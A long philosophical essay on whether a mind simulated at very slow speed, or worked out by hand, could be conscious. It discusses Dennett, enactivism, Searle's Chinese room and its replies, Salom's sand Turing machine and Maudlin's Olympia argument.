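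Her senses would fail too. A live camera feed would show her day and night alternating about twelve times a second, and people would walk past too quickly for her to see. The engineers could fix this by recording one second of the kitchen and feeding it to her over 11.6 days. Her simulated neurons would then go through the same steps as those of a fast simulation watching the same recording. She still couldn't catch the cup, so the recording would restore normal input but not control. If going through those steps is enough for consciousness, she would be conscious even without that control.

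The engineers could instead try to slow the kitchen. This takes more than moving things gently. An object that falls a distance d under gravity g lands after

t = √(2d/g),

so for a fall to last k times as long, gravity has to be k² times weaker. On the Moon, where gravity is a sixth of ours, falls take only about 2.4 times as long. To suit the simulated woman, gravity would have to be a trillion times weaker, which makes Dennett's "if that made sense" a sensible caution. If the engineers somehow slowed everything that matters, she would catch the cup and regain her intelligence and her title, though nothing about her computer had changed. Someone who still denied that she tasted the coffee would have to object to the computer itself or set a limit in absolute durations.

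In a closed simulation, the kitchen runs as slowly as she does, so she handles simulated cups as deftly as anyone. It is less clear whether she passes Dennett's test, which requires the power "to guide a locomoting body through the real world". She has no such body to guide, and a faster computer wouldn't give her one. If that disqualifies her, the problem is her isolation from the world rather than her speed. But the test may require only that her computer could run a robot if someone attached one. A fast computer would then pass, while a slow one would fail unless the robot's surroundings slowed down as well.

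The engineers might also let her write to a friend outside. A letter that would normally take ten minutes to write would take her 19 years. If the friend answered in a week, the reply would reach her after 0.6 simulated seconds, but her next letter would take another 19 years. (At a thousandfold slowdown, the same letter would take a week, and the friend might suspect nothing.) A flood warning from her would come too late, but a mathematical proof or an opinion of her sister would be as good as ever. She can't respond quickly, but she can still understand a question and work out an answer. The friend can't tell from the delay whether she felt anything as she wrote, and couldn't have told from a prompt answer either.

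### Experience as a relationship with the world

Supporters of the enactive view reject the assumption behind these verdicts, that the woman's consciousness depends on what goes on inside the machine. Thompson and Cosmelli (2011), in *Brain in a Vat or Body in a World*, describe consciousness as a process in which a living body regulates itself while it interacts with its environment. *Toward Enactive Artificial Intelligence* (2026) emphasises that this interaction is continual and happens in real time. In theories of this family, according to the AI consciousness assessment framework *From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026), what an experience is like depends on how sensations change as a creature moves and on what its surroundings allow it to do. On these theories, the interaction is part of the experience itself, so an AI system would need at least some sort of body to be conscious.

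Thompson and Cosmelli ask what it would take to keep a brain alive and conscious in a vat. The blood supply to each region would have to adjust from moment to moment to what the neurons there were doing. Much of that activity starts in the brain itself, so no outside controller could manage the supply alone, and the brain would have to help regulate the vat. For the brain to see normally, a device would have to stimulate every fibre of the optic nerve in step with the eye movements the brain was trying to make. The brain would therefore need artificial senses and muscles under its own control, which would make the vat a body. They conclude that the brain alone can't explain consciousness, and that a brain without a body no more has experiences than a stomach without a body digests.

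Ned Block, whose view Thompson and Cosmelli attack, replies that the body only helps to cause experience. He thinks that if the right brain state came about by chance, the experience would come with it. Thompson and Cosmelli see no scientific reason to believe this. But their argument doesn't rule it out, because something can be indispensable to a process without being part of it. For example, a radio can't play music without a power supply that adjusts to the current it draws, but the power supply isn't part of the music.

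If they are right, though, the woman could lose more than her competence by falling behind. Suppose that seeing a cup is a relationship that she keeps up by looking, reaching and adjusting. A brain running a million times too slowly can't keep it up in an ordinary kitchen, so she wouldn't see the cup at all, even late. If she had a living body, she would fall behind that too. *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism* connects emotional experience with the brain's regulation of the body, which includes raising blood pressure when a person stands up, to prevent fainting. A correction that normally takes a second would take the slowed brain 11.6 days.

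However, this argument, like Dennett's, is about relative speed. If the brain, the body and the kitchen all slow down together, the hand still reaches the cup and each correction still comes in time. The enactive view gives a reason to doubt that a slow mind in our world is conscious, but it doesn't set an absolute minimum speed.

Andy Clark has used speed to argue against the enactive view. He argues that if experience requires groups of neurons to fire within a millisecond of each other, the events that produce it must take place inside the brain, because the body passes on only slower changes. Thompson and Cosmelli object that light gets through the eye in a fraction of the time the brain needs to build up coordinated activity. They add that fast events in the brain may be necessary for perception but not sufficient, and that the state they most want to explain, being awake, changes much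 more slowly than any single perception. The dispute matters less for slow minds than it seems to, because slowing everything uniformly would slow the neurons' rhythms and the fastest changes the body can pass on by the same factor.

### Dreaming and paralysis

Dreams show that having an experience doesn't require dealing with the outside world at the same time. A person can dream that she is drinking coffee in a café while her eyes are closed and most of her muscles are limp, and she may sleep through an alarm. She isn't keeping pace with events in her bedroom, and running her brain a million times more slowly would hardly change that.

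Thompson and Cosmelli count dreaming as one of the ways a living body regulates itself. A dreamer's heart and blood vessels keep serving her brain, so dreams are no counterexample to the claim that consciousness needs a body. But then her brain has to keep pace with her blood supply, not with objects around her, such as cups. In an earlier paper, *Embodiment or Envatment* (2010), Cosmelli and Thompson accept that a brain generates most of its activity by itself, but say that keeping an organism alive requires a workable connection with the world through its senses and movements. An animal does need that connection over its lifetime, because it would starve if it only dreamed, but it doesn't need it at every moment, and a simulation doesn't need food.

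An enactivist could add that dreamers draw on years of handling real cups. But the engineers copied the simulated woman from someone with such a past, so she has traces of it too.

Some surgical patients have woken up during an operation while a muscle relaxant kept them completely still, and have later described what they heard and felt. Like a very slow mind, they couldn't have ducked a ball. Alva Noë, another enactivist, holds that perceiving partly consists in having and using bodily skills. These patients still had the skills but couldn't use them. Their brains were running at about the usual speed, so they aren't examples of slow minds, but their cases show that being unable to act in time is not, by itself, a reason to think that someone feels nothing.

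### Whether a simulated kitchen counts

Even if experience requires surroundings, a simulated kitchen might be good enough. Thompson and Cosmelli say that the brain in the vat needs "real (synthetic, not virtual)" senses and muscles, partly for a practical reason they take from Dennett. Even the fastest computer couldn't calculate every signal to the optic nerve in step with the eyes, and no one could store all the possible scenes in advance. But this is a problem only for a living brain, which keeps running while the computer calculates. A closed simulation can run slowly, so the computer can pause the woman's neurons until it has worked out how the light falls on the cup. It has to calculate only the scene she actually looks at.

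Other enactive objections apply regardless of computing power. *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), which classifies objections to digital consciousness, notes that enactive theories don't necessarily rule it out. In these theories, consciousness depends on an organism and an environment that shape each other, and doesn't arise because a system carries out a certain computation. An enactivist who thinks only a living organism can interact with its environment in this way will deny that the closed simulation is conscious, whatever its speed.

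Isolation might also affect what the woman's words mean. Hilary Putnam argued in 1981 that a brain in a vat, cut off from the world, couldn't refer to brains or vats (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy). By the same reasoning, someone who had lived only in a simulation might mean simulated coffee by "coffee". Her thoughts would then be about different things from ours, whatever her speed, but that wouldn't settle whether anything tasted bitter to her.

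*Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism* points out that a simulated storm would feel wet to a simulated person only if computation is enough for experience. But the reasons for treating the simulated person as real partly apply to the storm too. The numbers for a simulated cup affect the numbers for a simulated hand just as the numbers for one simulated neuron affect those for the next. Anyone who accepts the simulated neurons as a real process with real effects has little reason to dismiss the simulated cup as only a description.

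Someone could still hold that a computer can do the brain's part but that the body and its surroundings must be physical. Virtual reality isn't a counterexample, because someone who sees a virtual cup through a headset still has a real body. On this view speed matters a great deal, because to taste anything the woman would need a robot body and either a computer fast enough to control that body in our world or surroundings slow enough to suit her computer.

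## A mind worked out by hand

In a serial emulation, a person with a pencil could do the processor's work. Opponents of computational functionalism like this example because it sounds absurd. But replacing chips with people changes the speed and the material, and it also makes the working parts conscious and able to tell us what they notice.

### Paper machines and crowds

Alan Turing described such a machine in 1948. His "paper machine", as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, is a set of simple instructions in ordinary language that a person carries out. Turing wrote one that played chess. The operator receives a string such as "N–QB7", follows the rules and writes another string in reply. She needn't know that the strings are chess moves, or even that chess exists. During the Second World War, Turing had written similar instructions for human "computers" who helped decipher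 German messages and didn't need to know what their calculations were for.

In *The Game* (Dneprov, 1961), a short story by a Soviet physicist, 1,400 young mathematicians sit in rows in a stadium, take binary numbers from their neighbours, add their own numbers and pass on the results. The next day, Professor Zarubin tells them that they were imitating a Soviet computer called the Ural and had translated a sentence from Portuguese, which none of them speaks.

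Zarubin concludes that machines can't think. A delegate called Golovin objects that no one supposes a single neuron has thoughts either, since many neurons produce a thought together. Zarubin replies that the air over the stadium must then have been full of "machine superthoughts" that none of the thinking people below knew about. Golovin gives up too easily, because Zarubin has only made the idea sound silly. The stadium is a weak test anyway. If everyone handled about 75 numbers, as the narrator did, the whole translation took around 100,000 steps. At that pace the crowd would need more than four million years for 10¹⁵ operations, a low estimate for one second of brain activity.

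Critics of functionalism later imagined crowds that copy a mind more closely. In 1974 Lawrence Davis described a giant robot with telephone lines and offices full of clerks in place of a nervous system. If a functionalist theory of pain is true, the clerks can put the robot in real pain just by doing their jobs. In Ned Block's 1978 version, every citizen of China has a list of phone numbers and calls all of them when his own phone rings. The calls follow the same pattern as neurons triggering one another in a person in pain, and Block asks whether the nation could plausibly be in pain when no citizen is.

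Block's nation would be slow. If each citizen stands in for a neuron with 10,000 connections and each call takes ten seconds, passing on one signal takes more than a day. But the citizens all work at once, so the nation is closer to a uniformly slowed brain than to a serial emulation. (China would also need about 70 times its present population.)

David Cole reversed the example in 1984 by imagining that each of his own neurons is conscious and knows what it is doing. The neurons feel chemicals wash over them, fire, and release chemicals onto their neighbours. They would find it hard to believe that this activity produces a man who understands English, yet it does. So a worker's failure to see any sign of a larger mind isn't good evidence that there is none.

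Integrated information theory gives a better reason to doubt that the nation is conscious. Under the theory, overlapping systems can't both be conscious, so the nation and its citizens can't all have experiences, and the citizens plainly do. This reason depends on the citizens being conscious, so it wouldn't apply if simple machines answered the phones.

### Searle in the room

In the most famous example, one person follows the rules alone. Searle (1980) presented it in *Minds, Brains, and Programs* as a response to the work of Roger Schank's group at Yale, whose programs answered questions about simple stories. Given a story in which a man storms out of a restaurant because his hamburger is burnt, a program could answer that he didn't eat it. Searle, who knows no Chinese, imagines himself locked in a room with three batches of Chinese writing and English rules for matching symbols by shape.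 The people outside call the batches "a script", "a story" and "questions", and they call the symbols he sends out "answers". He becomes so good at this that no one could tell his answers from a native speaker's.

The argument is directed at what Searle calls strong AI, the view that a computer with the right program literally understands. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets it out like this:

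1. If strong AI is true, there is a program for Chinese that gives an understanding of Chinese to any system that runs it.
2. Searle could run that program without coming to understand Chinese.
3. Therefore, strong AI is false.

Searle also argued more broadly that programs handle symbols by shape alone, whereas thoughts are about things, such as hamburgers. If handling symbols by shape is not enough to give them meaning, he concluded, running a program is not enough for a mind.

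Searle's 1980 Chinese room argument was about understanding. Thirty years later he described it as also showing that running a program isn't enough for consciousness, but according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the original argument doesn't directly support that conclusion. A robot might feel as much as a dog does without understanding any language.

Suppose we apply Searle's argument to the simulated woman and her coffee, and a man works out her program by hand. He reports that he tastes nothing. This is compatible with computational functionalism, which implies that somebody tastes something bitter but not that the man does. To get a contradiction, Searle has to show that nobody else could taste it.

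He tries to do this with a second example, aimed at people who think the program should copy a brain and not just a conversation. The man now works a system of water pipes. Each connection stands for a synapse in a Chinese speaker's brain, and the rules tell him which valves to open. Searle says neither the man nor the pipes understand Chinese, and he calls it absurd to suggest that the two together might. His evidence here is the feeling that plumbing can't understand anything, whereas in the room he could rely on what he himself would understand.

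Leibniz had appealed to that feeling in the *Monadology*. He imagined enlarging a thinking machine until a visitor could walk around inside it as in a mill. The visitor would find parts pushing other parts and nothing to explain a perception. But someone walking through an enlarged brain wouldn't see an experience either, only cells releasing chemicals. If failing to see an experience counted against the machine being conscious, it would count equally against the brain.

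### Whether somebody else understands

The most common response to Searle is the systems reply. Its supporters agree that the man doesn't understand Chinese, but they say he is only part of a system, along with the rules, the stored symbols and the scratch paper, and that the whole system does understand it. They are making the same objection as Golovin, but they mean it seriously.

Searle finds it hard to believe that a man and some "bits of paper" could together understand what the man alone does not. Douglas Hofstadter and Daniel Dennett reprinted his article in their anthology *The Mind's I* (1981), with a commentary that *Minds, Brains and Programs* (2007), a blog post, reproduces. They complain that Searle's phrase hides how much paper there would be, probably millions or billions of pages, and that nearly all the understanding would be in the pages and almost none in the man. (They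 had misquoted the phrase as "a few slips of paper", and a letter in The New York Review of Books played down the difference.)

Searle replies that the man could memorise the rules and symbols, do all the calculations in his head and leave the room. The whole system would then be inside him, and he still wouldn't understand Chinese. Searle concludes that the system can't understand it either, because it is only a part of him.

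That conclusion doesn't follow, because a part of a person can do things the person can't. Jack Copeland points out that something in a cricketer's brain solves the equations needed to catch a ball, although the cricketer may be unable to solve them. A part of a person might likewise understand something that the person doesn't.

Memorising a program that copies a brain is also harder to imagine than it sounds. To store the woman's state, the man would have to remember about 10¹⁵ connection strengths, and his own brain has only about that many connections, which it already uses for other things. Searle can say that this is possible in principle, but someone who could do it would have a mind very unlike ours, and we have little idea what he would find by introspection.

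According to the virtual mind reply, the understanding may belong to a mind that is created by running the program and is distinct from the man, the paper and the system they make up. Cole argues that if someone outside asks in Chinese "How tall are you?" or "What did you have for breakfast?", the answers won't describe Searle. Similarly, if the program controlled a giant robot that smashed up Tokyo while Searle sat inside following rules, no one would say that Searle did it. One program could also answer in both Chinese and Korean, giving different memories in each language and denying in each any knowledge of the other. Since one thing can't have two incompatible sets of memories and beliefs, Cole concludes that neither mind is identical to the system that produces them.

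Tim Maudlin says that Searle has done nothing to rule out "simultaneously existing disjoint mentalities", meaning separate minds in the same place at the same time. Chalmers likewise says the Chinese room may contain two mental systems in one physical space. He calls the operator a demon and says we can learn nothing about the other system from the demon's own experiences.

These arguments show that if there is a Chinese mind, it isn't Searle's, but they don't show that there is one. A novelist can also answer letters as two characters who have different heights and tastes and don't speak each other's language. The characters are distinct from the novelist, but they don't feel anything.

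Roger Penrose objects to the virtual mind on other grounds. He imagines a room the size of India, with Indians doing the processing, and finds it very implausible that a "disembodied" understanding would arise from their work without affecting anyone's own consciousness. His objection resembles Zarubin's, and the reply about neurons works against it too. Stevan Harnad, who thinks Searle's argument defeats the systems reply, dismisses virtual minds as a resort to metaphysics. He has a point, because the only evidence supporters of the reply offer for a second mind is the conversation, which Searle says isn't enough.

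Christian Kaernbach reported in 2005 that he had tested the virtual mind theory empirically, with negative results. It is hard to see what result could settle the matter, because the person doing the steps can report only her own experience, and the virtual mind's reports would be no better evidence than the simulated woman's.

Searle says the systems reply begs the question, and his critics say the same of his confidence that no mind other than the man's is present. If the program copies a brain, functionalists can also appeal to the argument about replacing neurons one at a time, but to extend it to a man working with a pencil, they also need the premise that consciousness doesn't depend on speed.

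### A demon among the neurons

Hofstadter and Dennett think of stories like these as the output of a machine with five knobs. The knobs set what the simulation is made of, how finely it copies the brain, its physical size, the size and nature of the "demon" who carries out the steps, and the speed at which the demon works. Searle's room is one combination of settings, and John Haugeland proposed another in his reply to Searle.

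Haugeland imagines a woman whose neurons have lost the ability to pass signals to one another. Luckily, a tiny demon lives in her brain. Whenever a neuron would have released its chemicals, he rushes to the next neuron and tickles it in exactly the way the chemicals would have. He is so fast that he never falls behind, and the woman talks and acts as she always did. (Hofstadter and Dennett have him jump between synapses in trillionths of a second. For 100 billion neurons with 10,000 connections each, all firing once a second, he would have to be about a thousand times faster.)

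By the logic of the Chinese room, we should ask the demon what he understands and ignore the woman. Searle instead said that her neurons "still have the right causal powers" and just need some help from the demon. Hofstadter and Dennett then change the size and speed until the brain is as big as the Earth and the demon is as big and as slow as a person. They don't guess what Searle would say, but they think that anyone who listened to the woman before should keep listening to her.

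| | Searle's room | Haugeland's demon | The enlarged brain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Material | Paper and symbols | Neurons and chemicals | Neurons and chemicals |
| Level of detail | Concepts and ideas | Firing of neurons | Firing of neurons |
| Size | A room | A brain | The Earth |
| Demon | Human-sized | Tiny | Human-sized |
| Speed | One operation every few seconds | Dazzlingly fast | A normal human pace |

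At that scale, the gap between two neurons, normally about 20 nanometres, is a little under two metres, so the demon could easily step across it. If he tickled one synapse a second, he would need about 32 million years for one second of the woman's life, and her neurons would have to slow down to match.

Searle could accept that the woman in the enlarged brain understands and still say that nobody in the Chinese room does, since the room contains no neurons. He would then agree with the biologist who expects an evenly cooled brain to go on tasting coffee that the right material is necessary and speed isn't. Searle does seem to think speed unimportant, at least to his own argument. Churchland and Churchland report in *Could a Machine Think?* (1990) that when people complained about how slow his room was, he insisted that a slow thinker should still be a real thinker.

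Searle's argument doesn't help someone who objects only to slowness. A critic who says the Chinese room fails because it is slow has to admit that a fast machine running the same program might succeed, which Searle denies. A functionalist who gives the same explanation has to add a condition about speed, like the one Harnad accepted.

### Whether the man runs the program

Jerry Fodor came to deny what both sides have assumed so far, that a person who follows the rules really carries out the program. In 1980 he said only that a man in a robot's head is the wrong kind of causal link between its symbols and the world. By 1991 he was arguing that in a system that implements a program, each symbol must directly cause its effect. In the room, a symbol causes Searle to look up a rule, and Searle then writes the next symbol. On this view, the room doesn't implement the program that a Chinese speaker's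 brain implements, so what Searle understands while he works is irrelevant. Searle called this perhaps the most desperate criticism he had met, and complained that Fodor gave no argument for it.

Fodor's condition may be too strict. In an ordinary computer, a stored number doesn't change the next number directly either, because a processor fetches it, applies an instruction and stores the result. If a processor can come between a symbol and its effect, Fodor needs a reason why a person can't. He might reply that a person acts on her own decisions and can leave, as the student in the stadium did. But transistors can fail too, and if the student had stayed, her output would have depended on her input as reliably as a switch's. Someone who would follow the rule for every number she might receive meets the same standard as the staircase lamp.

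If Fodor is right, a mind worked out by hand isn't conscious, or at least functionalism gives no reason to think it is. The problem would be how its symbols affect one another, not its speed or the use of paper. His argument wouldn't apply to a chip that ran at one step a century with no one inside it.

In a 2007 paper, Sprevak questions a different assumption, that a system such as Searle in his room can run any program. A man with a pencil can't do the job of an airbag controller. If a mind is also a computation with timing or simultaneous events built into it, the man can work out what each neuron would do, but he isn't carrying out the computation.

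Searle later went further, arguing in *Is the Brain a Digital Computer?* that computation, unlike mass, isn't a physical feature of things. Something computes only because someone treats its states as symbols. He says that on the textbook definition, the wall behind him is running the word processor WordStar, because some pattern in the movements of its molecules matches the program. If so, it isn't a purely physical fact that the man in the room is running a program, and Searle admits that his original argument assumed it was. He accepts that a stricter definition, with conditions about how the states cause one another, might exclude the wall, but he still thinks computation would depend on an outside interpretation.

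Hofstadter and Dennett had already answered a similar worry of Searle's, that if the room understands Chinese, a stomach might too. They replied that anyone can find a mind in a stomach, or a piano concerto in the bubbles of a fizzy drink, by inventing the code afterwards. To show that something has a mind, one must fix the code in advance and find that it keeps working as the system changes. Unlike a stomach, the notebooks in which a man works out the coffee program would pass this test, because he can write down at the start which entry stands for which neuron.

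### Slow systems and intuition

Steven Pinker thinks Searle's example works only because it is slow. Understanding is normally fast, he says, so when Searle slows the computation down far enough, we stop calling it understanding.

We can check this by changing only the speed. Suppose the man in the room works fast enough to keep up a normal conversation. He still doesn't understand Chinese, so the second premise of Searle's argument doesn't depend on slowness. But we may be more willing to believe that someone other than him understands it when the answers come promptly. Hofstadter and Dennett make this point about the slow version, where they find it hard to identify with a woman who answers about once a century.

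That is a fact about us, and it could mislead us in either direction. In a sped-up film, a bean shoot seems to feel around for its pole, but few people conclude that beans are conscious.

Churchland and Churchland try to show how little the intuition is worth with an example from physics. In 1864 James Clerk Maxwell suggested that light consists of electromagnetic waves. Suppose a critic of his takes a bar magnet into a dark room and pumps it up and down. According to Maxwell's theory this makes electromagnetic waves, but the room stays dark. The critic concludes that electricity and magnetism can't be what light is. His argument has the same form as Searle's:

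1. Electricity and magnetism are forces.
2. The essential property of light is luminance.
3. Forces by themselves are not enough for luminance.
4. Therefore, electricity and magnetism are not enough for light.

The third premise is false, but it looks obvious in the dark room. The Churchlands say the man's hand is too slow by a factor of 10¹⁵ to make visible light. A wave's length is the speed of light divided by its frequency, so a magnet pumped once a second makes waves 300,000 kilometres long, while a wave of green light is about half a thousandth of a millimetre long. Maxwell could correctly say that the room is full of light too feeble for anyone to see, though his critics would laugh at him.

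The Churchlands agree with Searle that the Chinese room doesn't understand Chinese, but for a different reason. They think brains work as networks of many simple units acting at once, and that step-by-step rules for handling symbols are the wrong design. They use their example only to show that a system can seem empty to us when it isn't. They think Searle exploits our ignorance of how understanding works, as Maxwell's critic exploited ignorance about light.

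Searle argued in 1980 that the formal properties of a program have no causal powers except to produce the next stage when the program runs. Electromagnetic waves, by contrast, heat things and move charges whether or not anyone interprets them. His point is fair for a program that isn't running, but when a machine or a person runs one, its symbols are physical marks that cause further marks, as several of Searle's critics have said. In Chalmers's parody of the argument, a recipe is only syntax, and syntax isn't enough for crumbliness, so nobody can make a crumbly cake by following a recipe.

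The luminous room can also be used to argue for the other side. Electromagnetic waves exist at every frequency, but people can see them only between roughly 400 and 790 trillion cycles a second. If consciousness is like electromagnetic waves in general, a crowd with pencils could have it. If it is like visible light, the crowd would produce something related to it, much as the magnet produces invisible waves, but nobody would feel anything. The comparison doesn't establish which is right, so it gives someone who is sure that slow systems aren't conscious a reason to be less confident, but no reason to think that they are conscious.

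Physicists can explain why the magnet's waves are invisible. Light arrives in packets called photons, each with energy

E = hf,

where f is the frequency and h is Planck's constant. A pigment molecule in the eye responds only if a single photon brings enough energy, and a photon from the magnet brings hundreds of trillions of times too little. Waving a stronger magnet at the same pace sends more photons but doesn't give any of them more energy. So the limit depends on how the wave's frequency compares with what a particular molecule needs, and a receiver of another kind could detect much slower waves.

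It isn't clear what would correspond to the eye in the case of a mind. In Pinker's version, it is outside observers, who fail to recognise understanding that is really there. But the simulated woman doesn't need anyone else to detect her taste of coffee, so the eye might instead correspond to some process in her own brain. That process would still respond if the whole simulation slowed down equally, but if the man worked it out by hand, it would exist only as numbers in his notebooks.

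## From a slow computation to a written record

A man who works out the coffee program by hand fills notebooks with numbers. Suppose a clerk later copies the notebooks page by page, without knowing the rules or what the numbers stand for. Hardly anyone thinks the copying would make the simulated woman taste her coffee again. Salom argues that people who accept that a slow computer can be conscious, and that classical physics is enough to explain consciousness, have no good way to avoid concluding that it would. He argues from the computer to the copy by making small changes to a wooden machine on a beach.

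### The machine in the sand

If speed doesn't matter, any machine that carries out the program will do. Salom chooses a wooden Turing machine, perhaps driven by the wind. Its head feels the depth of the sand to tell an X from an O, smooths the spot, stamps a new symbol and moves one step left or right. The program is itself part of the row of symbols, so the head can be very simple. One design he mentions needs only 22 instructions. (He also suggests a bored warehouse worker with a cigar, who draws the symbols with his finger.)

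The beach would have to be enormous. If each of a brain's 10¹⁵ connections took one symbol a centimetre wide, a single row of symbols would be ten billion kilometres long, more than twice the distance from the Sun to Neptune.

The simulated person is the android Data, who is strolling contentedly when a door slams on his finger. A million of the symbols can serve as a screen that shows a black-and-white picture of him for every tenth of a simulated second. Salom imagines one new picture every thousand years, so a simulated second takes 10,000 years. This is still ten times faster than the slow run of the coffee simulation.

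His Theorem 6 states that the sand and the head together can contain someone who feels pain as a human does. He wants readers to find this hard to believe, and asks what on the beach is in pain. It can hardly be the head, and only the reading and stamping physically connect the head to the sand. But Leibniz asked the same question about the mill, and it is just as hard to answer for a brain. Someone who has accepted substrate independence and speed independence has no new reason to object.

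### From computing to copying

Salom next changes the machine so that it never erases anything. After each step, the head writes the whole row again underneath, with any changes. The small machine that adds 1 to a row of strokes would leave this log, with X for a stroke, O for a blank and parentheses to mark the head's position:

```
Row 1   (X)  X   X   O
Row 2    X  (X)  X   O
Row 3    X   X  (X)  O
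Row 4    X   X   X  (O)
Row 5    X   X   X  (X)  stop
```

The machine can calculate exactly what it could before, so he sees no reason why it should now produce less experience.

One could still object that the sand log is organized differently from a computation that overwrites its earlier states. Kanai and Ma compare two devices that give the same outputs. The first keeps a number in one register and overwrites it at every step, while the second uses a new component for each step. They argue that the devices differ in internal organization, because no single part of the second plays the same role throughout, but they leave open whether this matters to consciousness. The sand log resembles the second device. Still, it would be surprising if Data's pain depended on whether the head reused the same patch of sand. Ordinary programs also often store a new value in a new place, as the serial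 emulation does with its two lists.

Suppose someone puts the head back at row 1 but forgets to smooth out the rows below. The head goes through the same motions, but every symbol it is about to stamp is already there. Salom asks whether Data suffers again. If he does, a second head placed further up would produce another Data, who is still enjoying his walk while the first one has hurt his finger. Salom adds that it would be hard to explain why a blind man running his fingers over the rows wouldn't have the same effect. If Data doesn't suffer again, stamping new symbols must be essential to his suffering.

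To find out whether it matters how the head chooses the symbols, he starts a second run on clean sand below the first. The second run has to produce the same rows as the first, so a head could simply copy them. He goes from computing to copying through three intermediate heads:

| Head | How it chooses the next new row | Does the latest new row affect the next? | Do the program's rules affect the next row? |
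|---|---|---|---|
| Computing | Works it out from the latest new row | Yes | Yes |
| Computing from the log | Works it out from the matching old row | No | Yes |
| Copying, then computing | Sets the stamp by copying, then works out the answer and resets the stamp if necessary | No | Yes |
| Broken | As above, but the gears that do the working out can't move the stamp | No | No |
| Copying | Copies the answer from the old log | No | No |

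Salom defends each change by saying that it makes no difference to the sand. The old and new rows are identical, so it shouldn't matter which one the head reads. When the head copies first, the stamp is already in the right position before the gears act on it, so disconnecting them removes a part that wasn't doing anything. If the head produces experience with the gears disconnected, taking them out shouldn't end it. A head that only copies must therefore produce experience if one that computes does.

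In Salom's argument, it hardly matters who copies the symbols or onto what. If we replace X with 1 and O with 0 and join the rows end to end, the head is writing one enormous number. Salom concludes in Theorem 7 that if classical physics is enough to explain consciousness, a human brain is no more able to produce experience than the writing of a certain sequence of digits.

He also offers a variation in which the two heads are almost the same device. Rule 110 is a procedure that replaces each symbol in a row according to that symbol and its two neighbours, and with a suitable starting row it can carry out any computation. A wooden cylinder with eight patterns on it could apply the rule. A similar cylinder could copy a row by checking one symbol at a time instead of three. Salom concludes that such a small difference in the wood can't determine whether anyone is in pain. But the important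 difference is in what each device reads. The Rule 110 device works from its own latest row. If the copying device did the same, it would repeat that row for ever. It reproduces Data's afternoon only because an earlier machine worked it out and left the log in the sand.

### Whether a copy carries out the program

The usual reply to such arguments is that copying a computation isn't carrying it out. Salom agrees, but says that "computation" is only our name for certain movements of sand and wood, so anyone who gives this reply must find a physical difference between copying and computing. Many functionalists look for one in what the heads would do if the sand were different. Suppose someone smooths out the third X in the first row of a new run of the adding machine. The computing head now stops after three steps and leaves three strokes. The copying head puts the missing stroke back in the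 next row anyway and finishes with four.

In the 1990s Chalmers built this kind of difference into his account of implementation. On that account, a system implements a program only if each state the program allows would lead to the right next state, including states that never occur in the actual run. If the program's state has many parts, such as a number for each neuron, each part must correspond to a separate part of the system. The copying head fails the first condition because the next row doesn't depend on the latest one.

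These conditions also answer Hilary Putnam's broader 1988 claim that every ordinary object implements every finite automaton, a simple abstract machine with a limited number of states. A rock is never in quite the same physical state twice, so we could list its states over an hour beside the states of the coffee program and pair them in order. If such a pairing were enough for implementation, the rock would be running the program. Searle's claim that his wall runs WordStar is similar.

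The rock's states match the program's only along the one run that somebody has written down. Nothing in the rock corresponds to how the coffee would have tasted to the simulated mind with sugar in it. The condition about separate parts is also needed, because Chalmers conceded that any object with a clock and a dial could meet the first condition for a simple program without inputs. The clock supplies a new state at every moment, and each setting of the dial gives a series of states for a different starting point. It is much harder to find 100 billion separate parts of a rock that affect one another as the simulated neurons do.

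John Mark Bishop uses Putnam's idea to argue against computational theories of consciousness. According to the philosophy blog Conscious Entities, he reasons that if a certain series of states were enough for experience, such series would occur everywhere, and there would be minds in every object, like dancing pixies. He finds this absurd and rejects the computational theory. He answers the objection about branches by imagining two robots that start with the same program. An optimiser then deletes the code that one robot won't reach on this occasion, but keeps the tests that choose between branches. Bishop thinks it would be odd if unused code alone made one robot conscious and the other not.

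The blogger replies that Bishop has undermined his own argument. A mere series of states might occur by chance in all sorts of places, but a series connected by conditional tests is much rarer, even with the unused branches removed. That seems right, and it answers the worry that conscious pixies would be everywhere. Whether the unused code matters is a separate and harder problem.

### Olympia

Maudlin (1989), in *Computation and Consciousness*, imagined a machine that turns this problem into an argument against computational theories. He begins with three claims:

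1. Any system that runs the right program on the right data has a certain experience, such as a toothache.
2. No system has that experience unless it is carrying out a computation that isn't trivial.
3. What a system experiences during a period depends only on its physical activity in that period, so adding or removing an object that doesn't interact with it changes nothing.

Computational functionalists usually accept the first two, and most people who study the brain assume something like the third. Maudlin argues that the three claims can't all be true.

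He starts with an ordinary clockwork machine called Klara, whose tape is a row of water troughs. A full trough stands for 1 and an empty one for 0. Then he builds Olympia, which does the same job with as little activity as possible. He lines up the troughs in the order Klara visits them during a particular run, using pipes to connect troughs that represent the same place on the tape. An arm then travels along the row, filling or emptying each trough as Klara would have done.

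In the adding machine's case, the arm would pass three full troughs and fill the fourth. But the arm isn't adding, because it would do the same whatever the troughs contained. If someone had emptied the third trough, Klara would have filled that one and stopped, while the arm would pass it and fill the fourth.

Maudlin corrects this with spare machinery. He puts a float in every trough, set at the level the water should have when the arm arrives. Each float is chained to a complete copy of Klara, and a block of wood between the copy's gears holds it at the matching point in the run. If the third trough is empty when it should be full, its float drops, the chain pulls out the block, and that copy of Klara takes over while the arm stops. Olympia would now respond correctly to any contents of the tape, so it is running the program.

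However, if the troughs hold what they should, no float moves and no chain tightens, so the copies of Klara stay still and only the arm does anything. The first claim implies that Olympia has a toothache, and the second implies that the arm alone does not. But the physical activity is the same with or without the copies, so by the third claim they can't affect whether there is a toothache.

The copies may be as big as the solar system, which makes them hard to dismiss as irrelevant, so Maudlin describes smaller changes. Someone could hang a thin piece of metal between the gears of every copy without touching them. The gears would then jam if a float ever dropped, so Olympia would no longer run the program. Or the chains could slowly rust until they would snap if pulled. On a computational theory, Olympia's toothache would disappear on the day the chains became that weak, even though the arm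 moved exactly as before.

He makes the same point about brains. Suppose doctors record every neuron in a woman's brain during two periods and find identical activity, but between those periods a connection that played no part in either has broken. The break changes what her brain would have done in other circumstances, so a computational theory allows that she was conscious the first time and not the second, though no doctor who saw the recordings would believe that.

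Maudlin argues that a difference in what would have happened need not be a difference in what is happening. If a ball always takes the same path down a pinball table, we can remove pins it never comes near without changing how it rolls. Removing them changes where the ball might have gone after a different push.

Olympia poses a problem for the usual reply to Salom. If the copying head fails to produce Data's pain only because it wouldn't have responded to different sand, we could add spare computing heads that would take over if the sand were different. On that account, adding these heads would restore Data's pain, even if they never moved.

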